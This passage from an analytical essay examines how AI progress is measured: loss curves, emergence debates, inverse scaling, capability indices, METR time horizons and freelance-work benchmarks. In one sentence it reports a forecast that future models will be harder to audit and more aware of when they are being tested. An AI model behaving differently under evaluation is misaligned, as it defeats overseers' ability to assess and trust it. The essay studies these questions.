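| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose 22 points while the loss fell by 0.002. Much of that gain came from *reinforcement learning*, a kind of post-training in which a model attempts tasks and developers reward the successful attempts. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet likewise had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

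GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower, so loss alone does not reliably rank models by ability. GPT-4.5 still scored ten points higher than GPT-4o, and neither had the training in long reasoning that o1 and o3 had. Of these two models with similar post-training, then, the one with the lower loss was more capable. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". A low loss is a reason to expect at least a certain level of ability, provided the post-training is competent, while a high loss is a weaker reason to expect little ability.

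Chain-of-thought reasoning doesn't show up in the loss because the loss measures how well a model predicts the next token of an existing text when it can't write out intermediate steps first. Similarly, a mental arithmetic test wouldn't show that a pupil had learned long division if the pupil could do it only on paper.

Pachocki replies that pretraining creates latent abilities, which prompting or reinforcement learning then draws out. Pretraining had already enabled GPT-4 to use chains of thought, and OpenAI built its reasoning models on that ability. On this view, OpenAI spent the years of flat loss drawing out abilities that GPT-4 had gained in pretraining.

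This is plausible, and it explains why reinforcement learning worked on GPT-4-level models when it might have done little for GPT-2. But it can't yet be tested, because whenever a model gains an ability without a fall in loss, anyone can say the ability was latent all along. To make the reply testable, its supporters would have to predict how much ability post-training can bring out of a model at a given loss, and nobody has published a formula for that.

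The timing of the two accelerations doesn't match either. Epoch AI found that three of its four measures of ability sped up around when reasoning models arrived, while OpenAI's loss was flat. Developers had begun to use more reinforcement learning and more compute for answering within the same few months, so their effects are hard to separate. The fourth measure rose in a straight line throughout. It came from WeirdML, a set of unusual programming problems that allows a model five attempts and no outside tools. METR's sevenfold acceleration in loss came over a year later, and it shouldn't be read as a sevenfold acceleration in ability.

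### Doubts about the measurement

OpenAI measures loss per token, and it changed its tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. Suppose the old tokeniser divides a file into 1,000 tokens and a model's average loss is 0.91, for a total of 910. If a new tokeniser divides the same file into 950 longer tokens, a model that predicts the file equally well will have an average loss of 910/950, or about 0.96. A model that scored 0.904 with the new tokeniser would therefore be much better than one that scored 0.91 with the old one. The 5% difference is hypothetical, but if OpenAI made no correction, the change of tokeniser could explain some of the apparent plateau after GPT-4. It would not affect the fall in 2026 as long as OpenAI kept the newer tokeniser.

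Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it but considers it possible, and says OpenAI admits that the amount of held-out data is small. In a small sample, a few odd files can strongly affect the average. But every model is tested on the same files, so odd ones should affect the curve's overall height more than its changes from model to model. A subtler worry is that a company that checks its ideas against the same files for years will tend to keep the ideas that work well on those files. Kaplan also warns that loss would become easier to game if regulators or companies made it a target.

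Microsoft has provided a partial check. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs the company's AI division, reported that its MAI-2 Base model has a log-perplexity of 0.819 on OpenAI's test data, about the same as the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft used the same data and tokeniser, so the two numbers are directly comparable. Another company has therefore reached losses similar to those of OpenAI's 2026 models, which makes it less likely that such low losses are peculiar to OpenAI's training. However, one number can't confirm the shape of a curve, and few other developers could repeat the comparison, because Microsoft has unusual access to the data. Suleyman suggests that companies with different tokenisers report bits per byte instead. This measure divides the total loss by the length of the text in bytes, which doesn't depend on how the text is split into tokens.

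Pachocki adds that nobody knows the floor, which is the loss that remains because some of the text is unpredictable. If the floor for OpenAI's code is 0.5, the fall from 0.99 to 0.76 removed 47% of the loss above it. If the floor is 0.7, the same fall removed 79%. He expects the curve to flatten near the floor while smaller falls bring larger leaps in intelligence. He may well be right, but then an observer couldn't use the slope of the curve to judge how fast ability is growing.

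### The dispute over emergent abilities

The risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky said of OpenAI's chart that nobody on Earth had predicted "which capabilities would fall where on this y-axis". Pachocki agrees that this wasn't at all clear beforehand. He now expects more transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, but says he doesn't know what they will be.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Their examples included arithmetic with two- or three-digit numbers. Small versions of GPT-3 got almost none of the problems right, and more compute barely helped until the model reached 13 billion parameters, when the score rose sharply. Someone extrapolating from the smaller models would have predicted continued failure.

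Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the sharpness came largely from the scoring. Suppose that an answer has ten tokens and earns a mark only if all ten are right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰:

| Each token right | Whole answer right |
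|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The left column could improve steadily, in line with the loss, while the right one stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the arithmetic by how many tokens were wrong, the jump largely disappeared. They also produced artificial jumps in image-recognition models by choosing a harsh enough score.

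For some purposes, an all-or-nothing score is the right one. An engineer can't use a bridge calculation that gets nine of ten digits right if the first digit is wrong. In such cases the jump in usefulness is real, even if the underlying improvement was gradual. Schaeffer and colleagues offered hope that people could anticipate the jump by tracking a smoother measure.

Developers have sometimes predicted a large model's performance from smaller ones. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) says the company predicted the model's final loss on the company's own code from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve a selected set of programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. But in 2024, Du and colleagues found that on some tasks, models did no better than chance until their loss fell below a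 threshold, even with continuous metrics.

Work since then has found performance more predictable on some tests than on others. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2025), Schaeffer and other colleagues traced one difficulty to multiple-choice questions. As models grow, the probability they give to the correct answer changes fairly predictably, but the score also depends on the probabilities they give to the particular wrong answers, which are much harder to forecast. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho found that performance followed a smooth, predictable trend as loss fell on only 39% of 46 tasks, and that apparently harmless changes to an experiment could alter a trend completely. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues were more optimistic in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream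 Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025). They predicted benchmark accuracy directly from the training budget and did better than with the usual two-step method, which compounds errors by predicting loss first and then accuracy from loss.

All these methods need tasks with known answers. That is a serious limitation in OpenAI's main case, because nobody can compute the probability a model assigns to the proof of an open problem before somebody has found the proof. Researchers could afterwards measure the probability that older models assign to it. If that probability had risen steadily for years, the mathematical breakthrough would look more like GPT-3's arithmetic scores. Even this test would be imperfect, since a theorem can have many proofs and a model might be close to a different one.

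### Larger models and longer reasoning that do worse

Models with lower loss do worse on some tasks. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues ran a contest to find such tasks and described 11 winners in *Inverse Scaling* (2023). In one, the model is instructed to end a quotation with "heavy" and then given the opening, "Absence makes the heart grow". Larger models were more likely to write "fonder" instead. They had learned the proverb better, which lowered their loss on ordinary text but made them worse at following the instruction.

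Many of these declines turned out to be temporary. *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested the contest's tasks on Google's PaLM, which was trained with about five times as much compute as any model in the contest. Performance fell with size and then rose again on six of the 11 tasks, and kept falling on only four. GPT-4 later reversed the trend on a task in which a model must judge whether a bet was sensible regardless of its outcome. Declining performance across small models therefore can't be safely extrapolated to larger ones, and neither can flat performance.

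More recent cases involve longer reasoning rather than larger models. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks on which models became less accurate the longer they reasoned. In one type of question, a person has an apple and an orange, and the model must say how many fruits they have despite being given an irrelevant probability about the variety of apple. The longer Claude models reasoned, the more such details distracted them. OpenAI's reasoning models mostly ignored the distractions but tended to mistake a problem for a famous one it resembled.

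Extra pretraining can also make a model perform worse after fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of a small open model, one pretrained on 2.3 trillion tokens and the other on 3 trillion. After the same training to follow instructions, the version with more pretraining did over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks. So even Kaplan's lower bound depends on how well a model responds to later training.

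These are exceptions, and researchers had to search for most of them. A lower loss still usually means a more capable model. But the loss is an average over a large body of text, and it can fall while performance gets worse on the particular task a user needs.

### A weak and a strong scaling hypothesis

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argue that people who say "scaling works" conflate two hypotheses. The weak one is that loss falls as a power law in compute. The strong one is that new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly as loss falls.

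The weak hypothesis is easy to test, because training a larger model could show that loss has stopped falling. It has passed many such tests. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin nonetheless call it uninteresting, since few people would care about loss if it were unrelated to ability. Outsiders also have trouble testing it on the newest models. OpenAI's chart arranges loss by release date rather than compute, so a steep fall could come from larger runs, better methods or both. Compute may have contributed less than people assumed. Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, well below Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 the year before.

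The strong hypothesis is the one that matters to most people, but Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argue that nobody can falsify it in its present form, because its supporters don't say which abilities will appear or when. Any new ability in a larger model counts in its favour, and if none appears, one may still arrive with the next model. Psychologists and neuroscientists also talk of abilities emerging from simpler parts, but they try to explain abilities that people are known to have, such as language, so their explanations can be shown to be wrong.

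The difficulty of measuring AI abilities adds to the problem. Tests of human memory or reasoning rest on extensive knowledge of how human minds develop and what people use them for. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin say that AI has no comparable theory, so researchers don't know which abilities to look for or whether a given test measures one. They also find Wei's definition of emergence too broad, because it would make nearly every human ability emergent, including speaking in sentences, which older children can do and infants can't.

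Pachocki's forecast of "transformative capabilities" at 0.68 to 0.70 doesn't name a specific ability, so almost any impressive result could count as a success. But he also expects models in this range to be harder to audit with current methods and more aware of when people are testing them. Researchers can measure both, at least roughly, and could find that he was wrong.

There are also many possible hypotheses between these two. For example, "A model with a loss of 0.70 will solve at least half of the problems on this list" is a claim about ability that could turn out to be false. OpenAI made this kind of prediction about GPT-4's programming. Open problems in mathematics suit such forecasts because no model can have memorised the answers and a proof is either valid or not. A developer would only need to publish the list, the expected loss and the planned post-training before the model was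 ready.

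## Whether ability can be measured on one scale

Counting is enough to check whether a model solved half the problems on a list. Most claims about AI progress are broader, such as that one model is twice as capable as another, or that models are improving faster than they did last year. Whether these claims make sense depends on the kind of number used to measure ability.

### Order, distance and ratio

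An *ordinal* scale only puts things in order. Places in a race are ordinal, because they show who finished ahead of whom but not by how much. On an *interval* scale, equal differences mean the same thing everywhere, so a rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is as large as a rise from 20 to 30. But 20 degrees isn't twice as hot as 10, because 0°C is only the freezing point of water. A *ratio* scale, such as length or duration, also has a true zero, so one value can be twice another.

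"Model B is more capable than model A" requires only a ranking. "Models are improving twice as fast as before" requires a scale with at least equal intervals, because it compares the gains in two periods. "Model B is twice as capable as model A" requires a ratio scale.

Suppose the best model's time horizon is one hour in the first year and doubles every year. The last column below shows how many pieces a manager would have to split an eight-hour job into for each piece to fit within the horizon.

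| Year | Horizon in hours | Logarithm (base 2) | Pieces in an eight-hour job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 8 | 3 | 1 |

Measured in hours, the yearly gains are one, two and four, so progress accelerates. Measured by the logarithm, the gain is one every year, so progress is steady. The number of pieces falls by four, then two, then one, so by that measure progress slows down. All three columns rank the same models in the same order. Hours are a ratio scale for time, but not necessarily for ability.

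Some claims about speed require only that levels of ability can be ranked. If one company took 12 months to get from GPT-4's level to GPT-5's and a rival took six, the rival was twice as fast over that gap, however large the gap is. A claim that progress is accelerating is harder to support because it depends on the relative sizes of two different gaps.

### An index built from many benchmarks

Epoch AI calculates its Capabilities Index with *item-response theory*, a set of statistical methods that test designers use to estimate how able the pupils are and how hard the questions are from the same set of answers. The formula is

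expected score = σ(a × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x).

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is a slope that shows how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. With a slope of 1, a model scores 50% when its ability equals the difficulty, 73% when its ability is one unit higher, 88% when it is two units higher, and 95% when it is three units higher.

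This makes it possible to compare models that were tested on different benchmarks. Suppose model A scores 88% on an old benchmark and 27% on a new one, both with a slope of 1. Its ability is two units above the old benchmark's difficulty and one unit below the new one's, so the new benchmark is three units harder. Model B was tested only on the new benchmark and scored 73%, which puts it one unit above that benchmark's difficulty and two units above model A. The formula predicts that B would score 98% on the old benchmark. Epoch AI's program does this for all the models and benchmarks at once. It searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the known scores.

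The zero and the size of a point on Epoch AI's scale are arbitrary. Epoch AI chose to set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which defines a point as one-twentieth of the gap between them. It would also be wrong to call GPT-5 15% more capable, because a different zero would give a different percentage.

The order of models with similar scores can be uncertain. In Epoch AI's published scores, the December 2024 version of Gemini 2.0 Flash has 135.2 points (interval 124.3 to 136.9), and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 134.3 (interval 129.9 to 138.7).

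The spacing between models on the index comes largely from the choice of σ, an S-shaped curve, even though the index looks like an interval scale. This curve treats an improvement from 50% to 73% as equal to one from 88% to 95% on the same benchmark. That convention is sensible, but a different S-shaped curve might fit the scores about as well and space the models differently.

### Measuring difficulty in human time

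METR's time horizon uses a similar formula but expresses ability in a unit people already understand, the time a task takes a human. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how METR assembled 228 tasks, broadly from software engineering, and hired professionals to make timed attempts at them, typically about four per task. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable measurements and relied on an expert's estimate instead.

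Each model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = σ(β × (ln h − ln t)).

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's horizon, and β is a slope. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and the chance of success is 50%. This is Epoch AI's formula with ln h as the ability and ln t as the difficulty, except that the difficulties come from timing people on the tasks.

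The same curve gives the horizon for 80% success, which is h × (1/4)^(1/β). With a horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6, the 80% horizon is only about 1.2 hours. METR's results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 look much like this. At this slope, doubling the horizon raises a 50% chance of success on a task to only about 60%.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against several misreadings. The horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not how long they take models, which are typically several times faster on tasks they complete. The human times are for people who are new to the project, such as freelancers, and an experienced employee might need much less time. A 50% success rate is an average across tasks, not an even chance on each one. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on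 another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Where the horizon stands now

In METR's original data, from March 2025, the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or increased about 3.3-fold a year. According to *METR Time Horizons*, the pace has since risen to about tenfold a year, or a doubling roughly every three and a half months.

METR changed the tasks in January 2026, adding longer ones and removing some that were flawed. METR (2026) noted that the trend depends somewhat on the mix of tasks, and that it had not re-estimated models from before 2023, so nobody can compare the old and new growth rates over the whole period. The new tasks probably don't explain the whole difference between the two rates, because METR had already suggested in its original report that growth might have sped up in 2024, though it based that suggestion on only six models.

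METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Lee explains that the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection, which left METR with little evidence of the limits of its ability. The longest tasks were also the least well measured, because METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that were at least eight hours long.

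METR (2026) estimated, in a note on its modelling assumptions, that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. When METR repeated the calculation with only the private tasks, whose texts and solutions are not on the internet, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. The drop came almost entirely from excluding a few public AI research tasks on which the model had done unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on those tasks.

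Changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into successes lowered its 50% time horizon from 12 hours to nine, even though its record was strictly better. The failures on easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve, which moved the point where it crosses 50% to longer tasks. A model's 50% horizon can therefore fall when the model becomes more reliable on short tasks. The same change almost doubled the 80% horizon.

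In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In November it published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure".

METR's update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that call for judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

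### "About twice as fast"

From August to October 2026, METR staff also studied internal data at Anthropic. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public measurement behind this is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as reporting that scores since October 2025 have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The data include models that Anthropic has not released. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that Anthropic's earlier estimate, which excluded the newest of these models, was 1.7.

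"Twice as fast" therefore means roughly twice as many index points a year. If the company used to gain ten points a year and now gains 19, calling that twice as fast assumes that the recent points are equal in size to the earlier ones. The confidence interval accounts for noise in the scores, but presumably not for uncertainty about the spacing of the scale. METR also cautions that the index concentrates on tasks whose results are easy to check, and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. However, METR says that the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

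METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic is using more compute than before, but the rate of increase didn't rise in a way that would explain the change, so someone tracking only compute would have missed the acceleration.

METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but considers this figure very uncertain. Luisa Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, says that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. Outsiders can't check much of this reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

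In April, Epoch AI compared four metrics to study an earlier acceleration that came with reasoning models. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data for each metric and checked how well each curve predicted later results, mainly over the following six months. For Epoch AI's own index, METR's time horizon and a collection of mathematics tests, two straight lines described the data best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models made a single jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several other accelerating curves did almost as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise rate.

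Epoch AI used the logarithm of the time horizon. On a scale of hours, even a steady doubling would have counted as acceleration.

WeirdML, the metric that did not speed up, restricts models in ways that developers may not have trained them for. Epoch AI might also have missed a change, because it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The three metrics that sped up concentrate on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning works well. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence of a general acceleration than it would be if they covered more varied tasks.

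### Does ability have a vertical axis?

Some critics conclude that there is no good scale for plotting general capability. In their view, researchers can often rank models, but the method of measurement determines the distances between them and the shapes of the curves.

Time horizons illustrate the critics' point well. Opus 4.6's horizon was twice as long as that of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. If ability were proportional to hours, those two months would have brought as much progress as the entire previous history of AI, which hardly anybody believes. A logarithmic scale gives a more plausible picture, but people who choose it for that reason are fitting the scale to an impression they already had, so it can't also be independent evidence for that impression.

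Defenders of a common scale can reply that scientists used thermometers long before they had a theory of heat. Mercury and alcohol thermometers agreed well enough to suggest that both measured the same thing. A scale that agrees with other measures and predicts new results deserves some trust, even if its first version was partly a convention.

This reply has real support. METR found that a version of its formula with the same slope for every model predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than the alternatives it tried. In that version, equal intervals have a definite meaning, because each additional unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every task. A claim that two pairs of models are equally far apart on this scale could therefore turn out to be false.

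However, this scale measures success on METR's tasks. A person might have three times a colleague's odds of solving each problem in a mathematics exam without being three times as good a mathematician.

Nguyen and Fithian tested another assumption, that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for a model. They re-analysed METR's results for 26 models without assuming a shape for the relationship. Each doubling added nearly the same difficulty over most of the range, but difficulty barely rose between two and 30 minutes. A model that can do a three-minute task can often do a 30-minute one, so going from three to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

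The rise in time horizon from four minutes for GPT-4 to 40 minutes for o1 falls almost entirely within this flat region and probably overstates the improvement. Nguyen and Fithian's version predicted better than the shared-slope formula on all 12 of their measures, and its advantage was largest for models with horizons of two to 15 minutes.

They also plotted each model's estimated ability directly, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, the result was almost identical to METR's original chart, so METR's curve may represent ability on these tasks fairly well even where its labels in minutes and hours are misleading. But both analyses use the same test results, so their agreement shows only that changing the method made little difference, not whether other tasks would produce a similar curve.

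### What the tests are tests of

A test has *construct validity* if it measures what people take it to measure. Nguyen and Fithian suggest five questions for any scale like METR's:

- Do the tasks represent the real ones that people care about?
- Is one number for each model's ability and one for each task's difficulty enough?
- Does human time mean the same thing from task to task, and has somebody measured it well?
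- Does human time predict which tasks models will solve?
- Do equal increases in the horizon mean equal increases in ability?

Nguyen and Fithian test only prediction and equal increases, and assume that the other answers are favourable. The time a task takes humans predicts success well on METR's software tasks overall. But they point out that METR found only a low correlation with the same approach on video-understanding tasks, and that Mertens and colleagues found human time a poor predictor across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Where human time is a poor predictor of difficulty, a time horizon is hard to interpret, though researchers might still measure ability in some other way. Nguyen and Fithian also see no reason why the nearly straight relationship should continue for tasks longer than METR's current ones.

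In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that METR's benchmark gives almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of knowledge workers. He objects that its tasks are contrived and that its human completion times come from a small, biased sample of METR's own peers. METR acknowledges much of the criticism of its tasks. A computer scores all of them, none involves working with other agents, and very few punish mistakes heavily.

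If METR's testers were all twice as slow as typical professionals, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would stay the same. Unrealistic tasks could distort the doubling time too, if models are improving faster on tidy, checkable problems than on messy ones. METR says models do worse on messier tasks, and it has found similar exponential trends in other domains, though with very different horizons. Most of those tests are also fairly tidy compared with an ordinary job, and the best evidence on messy work comes from real workplaces.

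### One intelligence or many

Even perfect tests would not settle the disagreement about whether there is a single ability to measure. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, call the two sides intelligence realists and intelligence pluralists. Realists hold that intelligence is a single, universal capacity that people, animals and machines have to different degrees. Pluralists hold that there are many capacities, each tied to particular circumstances, and that no common measure covers them all. Many researchers lean one way without saying so, and intermediate positions are possible.

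A desert ant finds its way home by tracking how far it has walked and in which directions. This works very well on open ground but would fail badly in a forest, where landmarks matter more. A pluralist concludes that there is no best navigator in general. A realist answers that ants and people are both solving the problem of finding a good path under uncertainty, with different approximate solutions. The pluralist then denies that it is the same problem, because human observers grouped the two behaviours together.

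Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter gave the realist position a well-known mathematical form. They defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and their measure is a weighted sum of an agent's results across environments. The choice of weights can change which agent ranks first, as well as the distances between agents' scores. Suppose one model scores 90 in mathematics and 60 in writing, and another scores 70 and 75. With equal weights, the first model averages 75 and the second 72.5. If writing counts twice as much as mathematics, the second model leads by about 73 to 70.

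A model that is better at every ability ranks first however those abilities are weighted, and newer models have often been better at nearly everything. A single scale works best when abilities rise together and worst when developers improve some much faster than others, as they seem to have done with reasoning models.

Realists and pluralists can therefore interpret the same curve differently. To a realist, steady improvement across many tests suggests that models are converging on a general ability, and the lack of acceleration on WeirdML looks like the result of a weak measurement or an engineering problem that more training will fix. A pluralist thinks models are getting better at the particular things developers train and test, and that WeirdML's straight line is as informative as the three lines that bent upward. The models' poor results when they tried to design evaluations for METR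 can be interpreted in the same two ways.

These readings predict different things, so evidence could favour one over the other. Realism would gain support if judgment improved along with coding without any special training for it, while pluralism would look better if each ability improved only after developers worked on it directly. Pluralism has its own problem, as Oldenburg and colleagues point out. If every strategy that works in its own setting counts as intelligent, then nearly every surviving species qualifies and the word explains very little.

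An index can be useful even if pluralists are right. Statisticians measure the cost of living by averaging the prices of many goods, without assuming that there is one true price behind them. They have to state which goods they included and how much each one counts. Someone who used the Epoch Capabilities Index this way could say that models were improving faster on this collection of tests, but not that their intelligence was growing twice as fast.

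## From test scores to useful work

An employer who hears that models have gained ten points on an index still doesn't know whether one could do the company's accounts or redesign its website. Test designers prefer self-contained, easily marked tasks because such tests are cheap to run and hard to dispute. A lot of paid work is harder to mark. For example, a client may ask for a brochure that looks "more modern" but be unable to say what that means until a designer shows them one.

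A model can pass a test without doing the job well, even in programming, where work is relatively easy to check. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real problems from open-source software, and a model passes if its solution gets through the project's automatic tests. In March 2026, METR reported in its *Notes* that the projects' maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the passing solutions that recent agents wrote. METR added that human feedback might have made the agents more useful.

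In autumn 2025, OpenAI tried to test AI on more realistic work. Experts with an average of 14 years' experience designed tasks from their own industries, each of which would take an expert four to seven hours. Other experts then graded human and AI results without knowing which was which. One Useful Thing's *Real AI Agents and Real Work* reports that the humans won only narrowly, and that the AI lost mainly because of bad formatting and missed instructions. It also points out that the test measured individual tasks rather than whole jobs. A professor, for example, teaches, does research and fills out annual reports, so a model that does one of these well changes the job without replacing the professor.

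A few weeks later, agents did far worse on a test built from whole freelance projects. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collects 240 projects, most of them from freelancers on online platforms. The projects cover fields including architecture, video production, game development and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, though some took over 100 hours or cost over $10,000. Each includes the written brief, any files the freelancer needed, and the freelancer's finished work.

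An agent gets the brief and the files. Three trained evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The *automation rate* is the percentage of projects that pass. The evaluators judge what a client would accept without consulting the original clients.

An agent called Manus did best in October 2025, completing 2.5% of the projects, while GPT-5 completed 1.7%. The projects Manus completed were worth $1,720 out of $143,991, or 1.2%, so it succeeded mostly on cheaper work. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the agents' results, missing parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%. Some videos ran for eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes.

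Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% at high effort. Out of 230 projects, that would be a rise from about six to about 95. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21% in the same table.

High test scores turned out to be an early sign of usefulness for paid work, though in 2025 it was reasonable to conclude from this index that they meant little. Mazeika and colleagues had seen a hint of this when evaluators compared two agents' attempts at the same project. Newer models usually came closer to an acceptable result, even though nearly all the attempts failed. All-or-nothing scoring didn't show this improvement, much as it hadn't with GPT-3's arithmetic.

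The 41.3% may also be less certain than the 2.5% was. Evaluators agreed 94% of the time in 2025, but they were rejecting almost everything, and two people who each rejected 97% of the work at random would agree about as often. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as the work improved and its flaws became harder to spot. Evaluators were also spending only about 11 minutes on each judgment.

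The index also leaves out projects that require talking to the client or working in a team. A freelancer who gets a vague brief can ask what the client meant, and much of the skill may be knowing what to ask. Mazeika and colleagues say that even an agent with a perfect score might do worse than people on such projects.

### Task lengths inside OpenAI and Google

The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks the usual charts badly exaggerate what AI can do at work. In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), he starts from METR's time horizon at 80% success, which was about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Forecasters extend this to newer models with a rule of thumb that the horizon doubles with every five points gained on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Naam compares the results with data on the tasks that researchers at AI companies actually give their models. He calculates that models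 reach 80% success on these only for tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The extrapolated horizons are roughly nine hours and six hours, which are 33 and 41 times as long.

Naam also argues that the gap is growing. His Google figure, from the company's release of Gemini Argon, covers a single period, so the claim about growth rests on OpenAI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) gives success rates for March and October, and these allow a rough check:

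| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied horizon at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied horizon at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The last two rows come from fitting METR's type of curve to the two success rates, with each group of tasks placed at its geometric midpoint (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours). Two points are very few for a curve, and the 80% figures are far below the shortest tasks in the table. Still, Naam's 16 minutes looks about right, and so does his claim that the 80% horizon has grown slowly. The 50% horizon grew about 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, which is slower than METR's recent trend but still fast. It was also much shorter than the 12 hours METR had estimated for Claude Opus 4.6 in February. So the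 gap exists at both success rates, but real-world progress appears nearly stalled only at the 80% rate.

Part of the gap probably comes from differences in how METR and OpenAI measure task length. METR times skilled people who are new to a project, and Naam accepts that a specialist might be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates assume its own experienced researchers, that alone could reduce a 33-fold gap to about threefold. However, OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), used an AI classifier instead of timing people. The classifier estimated how long each task would take a human and judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out cases where the outcome was uncertain.

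Researchers also choose which tasks to give agents, and their choices change over time. OpenAI warned that this could explain some of the improvement, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). It could also hide some improvement if people who come to trust an agent give it vaguer and harder tasks of the same length. Naam adjusted his OpenAI figure upwards to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools, but nobody can adjust for a changing mix of tasks without knowing what the tasks were.

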